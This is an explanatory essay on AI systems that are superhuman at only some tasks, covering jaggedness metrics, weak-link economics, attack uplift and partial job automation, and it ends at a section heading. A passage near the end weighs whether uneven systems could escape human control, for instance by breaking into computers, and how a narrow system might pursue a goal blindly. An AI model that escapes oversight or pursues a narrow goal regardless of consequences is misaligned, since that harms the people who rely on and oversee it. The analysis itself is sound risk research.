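# How AI that is superhuman at only some tasks could cause large social upheaval before general superintelligence

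## What it means for an AI system to be superhuman at only some tasks

The abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have always been uneven compared with people's. As of December 2026, the best systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but none could do a plumber's job. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Much of the debate about the dangers of AI concerns future systems that outperform people at practically everything. A separate question is whether jagged systems could upset economies, armies or governments before then. The answer probably differs from one kind of harm to another, because each requires different abilities from the AI and different contributions from people.

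### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *AGI*, a background note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects several. The earliest, from 1997 writing on international security, requires systems usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework has five levels, from "Emerging" (on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). Other definitions use economic thresholds instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or world output growing at 10% a year. METR reserves the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical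 work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system with a fixed set of skills that covered most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's, and a product could meet the profit-based definition without being general at all. So people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI, as they did in September 2026, when Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the company's new model GPT-6 Astra as AGI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disputed it in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

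General superintelligence is a higher bar. It means AI that far exceeds the best people at practically all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have been better than any human player for decades, but they aren't general superintelligences because they excel at only one task. The term "transformative AI" instead describes an AI's effects. METR defines it as AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. That definition doesn't require generality, so an uneven system could in principle be transformative without being AGI.

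In US government documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" may simply mean AI. On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films.

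The label "super intelligence" (SI) tells a reader nothing about a system's ability, and its use has spread unevenly. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a State Department official told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in all their documents, and that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit to match. Giella found both terms on the State and Energy Departments' websites, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

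### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers observed before modern AI that machines and people have difficulty with different tasks. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while basic perception took a great deal. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy to people because their ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, was for a long time a fair guide to where machines would fail.

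Language models made the pattern of AI strengths and weaknesses harder to predict. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complicated language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Moravec's rule implies that arithmetic should be one of a computer's least likely weaknesses.

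The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it. Some consultants did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that graders rated about 40% higher in quality.

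The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet seemed sufficient but was misleading without a careful reading of the interview notes. On this task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the numbers don't show what a 2026 model can do for a consultant, but the general finding has held up better. Both exercises looked like normal consulting work, and, according to Morris and colleagues, the line between what AI could and could not do did not match how difficult the tasks seemed to people. Professionals relied on the tool for the wrong task because they saw no sign in it that the AI would do badly.

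### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify the metaphor, starting with a list of tasks. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can have as few as ten or twenty entries, but good scores on it may not carry over to real work. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret but can run to thousands of entries. A list drawn from how people currently use AI tracks economic effects, but only after they have happened.

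The next step is a human baseline for each task, either the adult population or a group of experts. Suppose people score μ on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of σ, and the model scores x. Its standardized score is then

z = (x − μ) / σ

which is how many human standard deviations the model sits above or below the average person in the comparison group. On some tasks this number could become enormous, and where no human can do the task at all it may have no finite value. The method therefore clips z at a limit C, for example 3, so that every score lies between −3 and 3. The set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those scores:

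J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the mean of the scores. An index of zero means that the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether above or below it. People are uneven too, of course, but because the baseline is human, a model with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth.

The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question American mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unstated rule. Humans average 6.24 correct answers on AIME (σ = 3.5) and solve 64.2% of the ARC puzzles on average (σ = 22.8). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20 questions right, so its mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, so its score there is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02.

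| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tests and also smoother, because it gained more where its predecessor was weak.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the arithmetic, and the figures support little beyond that. With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores, and a third test could raise or lower it considerably. The two tasks also use different baselines. The paper compares the models with a group it treats as experts in mathematics, but with people in general on the puzzles. If the general public were the baseline for mathematics too, the mathematics scores would be higher and both models would look more jagged.

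The tests' maximum scores also limit the index. A perfect AIME paper earns a score of 2.50 and a perfect run on ARC-AGI-1 earns 1.57, so any model with full marks on both has an index of 0.47, regardless of its other abilities. This partly explains Gemini 3 Pro's lower index, since it had already answered 14.25 of the 15 mathematics questions on average and had almost no room to improve. Clipping has a similar effect by design. With C at 3, a model that performs like the best person in a thousand gets nearly the same score as one that solves problems no person has ever solved. Assessing the risk of upheaval requires knowing which tasks a model is superhuman at and by how much, and the full profile is much more useful for this than the index.

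Morris and colleagues measure progress toward AGI by a system's capability floor, its level at the general skills where it is weakest. A system can perform above this floor at some tasks, and someone who tracked only the floor could miss those strengths until they had consequences.

### Why training produces uneven ability

AI systems' uneven abilities seem to depend largely on how easily a computer can check an answer. Developers first train a language model to predict very large amounts of text. Then they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. When software does the scoring, developers can run enormous numbers of attempts at little cost. A proof checker can check a formal proof, and tests can show whether a program works. There is no equivalent for a merger or a peace treaty, because the results take years to emerge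 and people still disagree about them afterwards.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training on such checkable rewards may increase jaggedness because it optimizes a model for specific goals, but they did not test this. Marcus, who is skeptical of these systems, has a similar view. He suspects that GPT-6 Astra, like other recent models, performs best where answers are verifiable, and he expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The pattern of results in 2026 fits this explanation well, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that companies put most effort into the skills they can sell or use themselves.

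Differences in available data also help explain why AI is superhuman at only some tasks. Some fields have produced huge quantities of written, worked examples, but there is very little written record of skills such as an experienced nurse's judgment or the ability to feel when a joint is about to strip. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the effects of having dense knowledge in some places and sparse knowledge in others. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points on it. Between two known points, the AI makes its best guess from the answers at those points. If the gap between them has length X, the expected squared error is zero at either end, rises to X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6 across the gap.

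Users of such a system run into its weak areas more often than the average gap in its abilities would suggest, because a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. On this account, scaling up a model makes it more reliable in general but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged.

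Gans's model is theoretical and assumes that knowledge is scattered at random. It describes how a system's reliability varies from task to task, whereas Morris and colleagues compare the system with people. Real developers can see a weak spot on a benchmark and aim training at it, which closes that gap faster than the model predicts but does little for gaps that nobody has measured.

### The profile in December 2026

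Mathematics is the clearest example. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (early December 2026), an analyst who writes as djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems in reasonable time. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November with the help of AI.

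One might suspect that the machines simply search faster for counterexamples. Djbinder checked and found no support for this: among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. The peak is a matter of proving things, in a field where software can often verify the proof line by line. (The same skill has a bearing on the encryption that protects the internet.)

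The weak spots are harder to describe, mainly because they keep changing, so a test that showed what AI lacked a year ago may no longer do so. ARC Prize designs its puzzles to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, and the third version, ARC-AGI-3, dates only from March 2026. It places a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, where the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of these games. ARC Prize reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best setup and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special setup. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

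ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a standard setup, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. The same model scored 37 points higher in its best setup, which preserved its internal reasoning from one step to the next and condensed it when the record grew long. The difference suggests that systems of this kind are still weak at retaining what they have just worked out, and that engineers can compensate for this from outside the model. This is only a little evidence about learning on the job, because a game lasts for a limited number of moves, while a new employee keeps learning how an office works for months.

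Marcus responded to the September results by arguing that success on a test with "AGI" in its name does not establish AGI, and that the key unknown is how robust the new ability is. That seems fair, since a self-contained game has a definite goal and a score, which make it much easier for an AI than most jobs.

Several definitions of AGI leave out physical work. METR's covers only non-physical work, and METR lists robots that could do virtually any physical task among the things AGI might later lead to. A system could therefore count as AGI and still depend on people for physical work in laboratories, factories and vehicles.

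### What counts as a large upheaval

"Large upheaval" can reasonably be defined as harm or change on the scale of a deep recession, a major war or the failure of a basic public system. In the recession of 2007–09, for example, unemployment in the United States roughly doubled, to 10%. A major war means fighting between large powers, or a conflict that kills hundreds of thousands of people. Basic public systems include electricity, payments, hospitals, elections and air travel. Hendrix describes a halt to all flights in the United States on November 13, 2026, after a reported telecommunications failure whose cause officials had not yet established. A halt like this would count as large upheaval if it lasted several weeks, but not if it lasted only some hours.

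This bar is far below the scale of the industrial revolution, which the term "transformative AI" calls to mind. It still excludes most AI events that make the news, such as layoffs at one company or an expensive break-in at another.

Morris and colleagues think that systems with high enough peaks could transform society long before their capability floor reaches AGI level. But they think a system whose floor stays at the "Emerging" level is less likely to have large effects, even if it is very good at mathematics, because affecting the world takes at least some memory and planning. They argue for both claims from first principles and don't test them.

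The condition looks right for a system that acts alone but too strict for one that works with people. Software that finds flaws in other software needs no grasp of politics or strategy if the person who runs it has both, and a general with a superhuman targeting system still does a general's work. How weak a system can be at other tasks therefore depends on what the people around it can supply, and how quickly. It may also depend on what those people are trying to do, because weak spots arguably hold back the benefits of AI more than the harms.

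## Why weak spots can delay the benefits of AI more than the harms

Most goods and services take many tasks to produce, and a failure at one can waste good work on all the others. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after cold weather made its O-rings, rubber seals between parts that lock together, too brittle to work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of an economics journal, describes how the accident partly inspired an "O-ring theory" of economic development. In this theory, the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process, which economists call a weak link, limits the whole. An AI system that is superhuman at only some tasks leaves many weak links, because people still have to do whatever it does badly.

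The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links will slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". A formula and some data support the claim about benefits. The claim about risks rests mostly on an analogy with a breaking chain, and it seems to hold for only some kinds of attack.

### What unlimited output of one task is worth

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In a simple version of the model, each task i produces an amount Yᵢ, and total output is

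Y = [ Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on each Yᵢ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as its output grows. At σ = 0.5 that exponent is −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1 / Σ(1/Yᵢ). Two tasks with an output of 2 each then give a total of 1/(½ + ½) = 1. If a machine makes the output of one task infinite, its term disappears and the total is 1/(0 + ½) = 2. The total only doubles because the other task's output is still 2.

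For the general case, suppose that a group of tasks earns a share s of all income. In competitive markets this share equals the group's part of the sum, so unlimited output of those tasks leaves 1 − s of the sum. With all other tasks held fixed, total output grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts software at about 2% of US output, so free and unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer. Unlimited output of tasks that earn half of all income would double total output. The increases for some other values are as follows.

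| σ | Software (2% of income) | A third of income | Half of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle column for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. The published version of Jones's essay assumes that AI might take over more work, but with a lower σ. Conversable Economist reports that in this version AI replaces half of all inputs and the gain is 19%, which matches σ = 0.2.

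The answer depends a lot on σ. At σ = 1 no task is essential, and infinite output of even one task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. They cite studies of how easily equipment substitutes for labor, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they show that σ for individual tasks can be no higher than these. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

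The formula underestimates the gains over longer periods because it holds the other tasks fixed. Some of the people and equipment previously used for the newly free tasks would move to other work. If all of them moved, and were as productive there as those already doing it, free output of half of all tasks would quadruple total output at σ = 0.5 instead of doubling it. This is roughly an upper limit, since workers such as accountants can't retrain as electricians in a month.

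### What past automation implies about growth

Jones and Tonetti also tried to work out how much past growth came from machines taking over new tasks. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several US industries and judge when machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in private-sector total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labor and equipment don't explain) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become faster at their old tasks, but this would have added little to productivity because people would have done the remaining tasks at almost the same pace as before.

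The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises above 100% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have shrunk if automation had been frozen. It also depends on ChatGPT's judgments about decades of industrial history. Jones and Tonetti checked what would follow if machines had taken over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated. In that case, they can show only that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3.6 points in their main estimate. With a gap that small, their method can't establish that freezing automation would have slowed growth much.

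The forecasts include a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. If machines improve at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In a faster scenario, machines across the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

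That last condition matters a lot in the long run. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, machines that did the other 95% perfectly would multiply output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, though, the paths look the same for about 75 years with or without such permanent human tasks.

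Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that people will remain the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, predicts robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ for human labor would no longer matter.

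This is a reasonable reply to a forecast for 2075, but it is about the world after AI has become less uneven. As long as machines can't do some essential tasks, whether for four years or forty, the formula applies to the tasks they can do.

Some objections apply sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a response to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, notes that nothing in the model is particular to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity in a fixed pattern across all tasks, but real companies have strong incentives to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also assigns each task to either a machine or a person, so better machines can't make people faster at the weak links. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers, which companies could expand through investment, and a separate feedback loop for AI research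 that improves AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, mentions a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

Coey's point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the most serious of these. Developers needed only about six months to get a model to a nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it is much harder to train a model to work on a building with seventy-year-old wiring. Coey doesn't model these changes, so it isn't clear how much faster growth would be.

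### Programmers who write more code than they ship

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task alone.

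Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the effect was smaller at every later stage. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, meaning finished versions with a version number, rose by 30%. Before a release, someone has to review the changes, merge them with other people's work and decide that the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti took from very different evidence, although the two numbers measure slightly different things.

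The study wasn't an experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. They chose the previous year because many programmers who appear not to use AI now probably use it privately. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether adopting any new tool produced the same pattern.

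It's even less clear whether customers benefited. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. The additional apps may be bad, or people may take a while to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

A count of releases doesn't show how much each release contains, so 30% could understate the gain. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and AI tools have improved since the data ended. An AI that could reliably review code would remove one of the human stages. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of the weak-link effect for AI, and the effect was large.

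Unlike these programmers, a criminal who uses the same tools to break into a bank doesn't need customers, a maintenance plan or a colleague's approval, and the code may only have to work once.

### When one broken link is enough

The production formula gives some support to Jones's claim that harms can come faster. With σ = 0.5 again, unlimited amounts of an input that earns 2% of income, as software does, would raise total output by 2%. But if an attack removed 90% of that input, output would fall to 1/(0.98 + 0.02/0.1) of its former level, a loss of about 15%. Both the small gain and the larger loss follow from the low elasticity of substitution.

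A loss of 15% would be far worse than an ordinary recession if it lasted a year. If engineers restored the supply after two weeks, the loss would be about 0.6% of a year's output. The calculation also leaves out improvisation, such as shops taking cash when card payments fail. So the formula suggests that damage to a weak link can cause harm out of proportion to the link's size, but the total harm depends on how quickly people can repair the link or work around it.

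Jones's own argument is about security. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, someone can do great harm by damaging a single link. The essay's abstract gives the example of a malicious person who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones writes that the benefits arrive slowly "but harms can come quickly", and gives Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as the example. An earlier slide applies the chain to production, where making 17 of twenty links infinitely strong may have only modest effects.

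Security can also depend on a chain of twenty parts. Suppose a payment network has twenty defenses, each guarding a different way in, and is safe only if they all hold. If each has a 99.9% chance of holding for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. Now suppose a new AI skill helps attackers, so that one defense has only a 50% chance of holding for the year. The network's chance of a safe year drops to 0.5 × 0.999¹⁹, or about 49%. By contrast, making 17 of the original twenty defenses perfect would have raised it from 98% to only 99.7%.

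The system in the example resembles a building with twenty doors, any of which lets a burglar in, but other systems resemble one door with several locks. If a burglar has to beat three independent locks and has a 10% chance against each, all three fail 0.1% of the time. An AI that raises the chance against one lock to 50% raises the overall chance to 0.5%, which is five times as high but still small. Real institutions usually combine the two designs, and locks that all run on the same software are less independent than they look.

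Defenders can use AI too, and a bank that finds its weak defense before anyone else can go back to 98%. But it has to check all twenty defenses, while an attacker can stop after finding a single weak one.

### Attackers have weak links as well

An attack, like other kinds of production, can fail at any step. Suppose an attack requires five steps, such as choosing a target, getting in, staying hidden, causing damage and preventing a quick repair. If the attacker succeeds at each step half of the time, the attack works about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An AI that made one step certain would raise this to about 6%. The same AI would add much more to an attack with only two such steps, raising its chance of success from 25% to 50%.

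Which step the AI can do matters even more. Suppose a capable group has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps but only a 1% chance at the fifth, because none of its members has the necessary skill. Its overall chance of success is about 0.7%. An AI that did the fifth step perfectly would raise this to 66%, roughly a hundredfold increase. The same AI would do very little for a group that was already good at that step or hopeless at the other four. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they had before. These examples suggest that uplift depends on the person nearly as much as on the AI, so a test with one kind of user may be a poor guide to how much the AI would help another.

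Attackers may also be able to try again. With a 3% chance per attempt, twenty independent attempts succeed at least once 46% of the time, and if AI doubles the chance per attempt, that becomes 71%. A factory that worked on only one day in twenty would go bankrupt, but a thief can accept that success rate if failed attempts have no consequences. Retrying is especially useful in attacks on software, where a program can make thousands of attempts. It helps much less when each failure uses up scarce material or gets someone arrested.

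### When people supply the missing skills

Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued both sides of this question. Morris and colleagues hold that complex catastrophic actions "rarely rely on a single narrow skill". They argue that planning a biological attack or exploiting a software flaw takes a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They therefore treat a rising capability floor as a warning sign in itself, because it could make it easier for dangerous peaks to develop and would help a system carry out a complicated plan.

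Yet they also warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before defenses catch up. Both claims can be true if people supply the skills AI lacks, such as an engineer's knowledge of which substation matters most.

The researchers leave open whether a floor at "Competent", one level above "Emerging", would be enough for large effects when combined with the right peaks. For misuse, the relevant floor seems to be that of the AI and its users combined. A foreign intelligence service already has planners, linguists and engineers, so it could use an AI with a very low floor. A lone attacker has to get nearly everything from the AI, and so needs one with a higher floor.

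A low floor may therefore do more to limit who can cause a disaster than to prevent disasters. That limit is still valuable. Jones remarks in slides from February 2026 that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and invites the audience to imagine that every person had one. States and large criminal groups are relatively few, and other states can threaten or bargain with many of them. Each time the floor rises, more people can cause a disaster, because the AI takes over another skill that an attacker would otherwise have had to learn or hire someone for. Recruiting people also carries risks for the attacker that using software doesn't, since accomplices can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police.

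A system's need for human help may reduce a different danger, that of the AI escaping human control. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may lack the broad competence to carry out plans across many fields. People would have to step in to bridge the gaps and would probably watch it more closely as a result. The researchers conclude that such a system arguably poses less risk of loss of control than one that is equally good at everything. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the system's weak spots include the skills it would need to escape, such as breaking into computers.

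They also describe a danger that weak spots create, the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman ability in one domain but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Depending more on people doesn't help much if they trust the system because of its successes elsewhere, as the consultants with GPT-4 did. All of these points are arguments rather than findings, and the DeepMind researchers call for studies of how jaggedness relates to actual risks.

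Finally, some harms depend on as many things as the benefits do. An army can't field a million autonomous drones without factories, batteries and people to maintain them. Employers can't replace an entire occupation until AI can do all of its essential tasks, or until they reorganize the work so that a few people can do what remains. Weak links should delay these harms about as much as they delay growth. Useful results that take few steps can also arrive early. The wave of mathematical proofs in 2026 did, because proofs don't have to be manufactured.

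## Jobs and wages when only part of the work is automated

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and an uneven AI can take over some of them long before it can do the rest. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that this could be good for workers, because if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes how a lawyer might stop reviewing routine documents and think more about strategy. But the same change could leave a firm with less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how a job's tasks fit together, and on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

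### How losing tasks can make a worker more valuable

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the O-ring theory to a single job. The worker's output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. The worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better with more time. A machine does its task at a fixed quality and takes none of the worker's time.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and a worker who spent all day on one of them would achieve a quality of 1. If the worker splits the day evenly, each task gets a quality of 1/4, and output, the product of the four qualities, is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. Machines then take over two tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker did, at 1/4. The worker can now spend half the day on each of the other two, so output rises to (1/4)² × (1/2)² = 1/64, four times its former level. The whole gain comes from the extra time the worker spends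 on the remaining tasks, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

In general, when machines of quality θ do k of the n tasks, and the worker does the rest, output is

Y = θᵏ × (1/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the machines can even be somewhat worse than the worker. In the example, two machines would break even at a quality of 1/8, half the worker's earlier quality. The following results are for machines with a quality of 1/4.

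| Tasks that machines do | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output | Compared with no machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 4 | no worker | 1/256 | 1 |

When a machine takes over the fourth task, output falls back to where it started, because no worker is left to use the time saved. If the original output was worth $100 a day and prices stay the same, three machines and a worker produce $400, while four machines alone produce $100. The worker now adds $300 a day, compared with $100 before there were any machines. That is the most the firm would pay, and a firm that can easily find another worker may keep most of the gain.

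The model assumes that more time always improves the result, which is doubtful for many tasks. Doubling the time spent on a legal strategy may improve it, but doubling the time spent on a delivery or a signature won't do much. If extra time added nothing in the example, automating two tasks would leave output at 1/256 and free half of the worker's day. The firm could then have one worker do the jobs of two and dismiss the other.

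### Why the last task is different

If machines get steadily better at everything, the worker's value first rises and then collapses. In the example, suppose the firm can either use machines for three tasks and keep the worker for the fourth, or use machines for all four.

| Quality of the machines | Daily output with the worker | Daily output without | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $400 | $100 | $300 |
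| 0.5 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 0.75 | $10,800 | $8,100 | $2,700 |
| 0.9 | $18,700 | $16,800 | $1,900 |
| 1 | $25,600 | $25,600 | $0 |

The dollar amounts are unrealistic because prices would fall long before output rose that much, but the rise and fall in the last column doesn't depend on them. The worker gains while better machines make the final task more valuable, then loses once a machine can do that task nearly as well.

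The AI's unevenness matters as much as its average quality. A system with a quality of 0.75 at all four tasks has the same average as one that is perfect at three and useless at the fourth, but a worker adds $2,700 a day alongside the even system and $25,600 alongside the uneven one, which produces nothing without a person. This is the reasoning behind the hypothesis that uneven AI complements workers while smoother AI replaces them abruptly. The arithmetic supports the hypothesis, but it is hard to test because few occupations have yet gone through the whole sequence with modern AI.

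Employers' incentives probably make the final step of automating a job more abrupt. Imas imagines that automating any one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the entire wage if this is the last task. Firms should therefore work hardest on automating a job when few of its tasks are left. One reader of the essay took it as a warning that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

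Adoption can also come in jumps earlier in the process. In the first table, one machine raises daily output from $100 to $237, and a second raises it to $400. If each machine costs $145 a day, one alone would lose the firm $8 but two would earn it $10, so the firm goes straight from none to two. If the machines had a quality of 0.24 instead of 0.25, the firm would buy none. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

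Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also predict lumpy automation, but for a different reason. In their model, how much of a job AI does depends on whether the steps it can do are consecutive in the workflow. They find that AI tends to carry out steps in chains, and that it does less of a job when the suitable steps are scattered among steps that need a person. If AI learned to do a step that separates two short chains, it could join them into a long one, which would change the job much more than the single step suggests.

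Before AI that is skilled at individual tasks can change the economy, it may often need to get better at working with others. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, separate an AI's competence at individual skills from its ability to coordinate with other agents. According to a summary by Imas, they argue that studying a single agent on its own is the wrong way to understand why the economy has changed so little, and that the most visible changes may come from better coordination, which most benchmarks don't yet track. If so, good scores on coding and mathematics are little help in predicting when firms will be able to reorganize around AI.

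### Whether a more productive worker keeps the job

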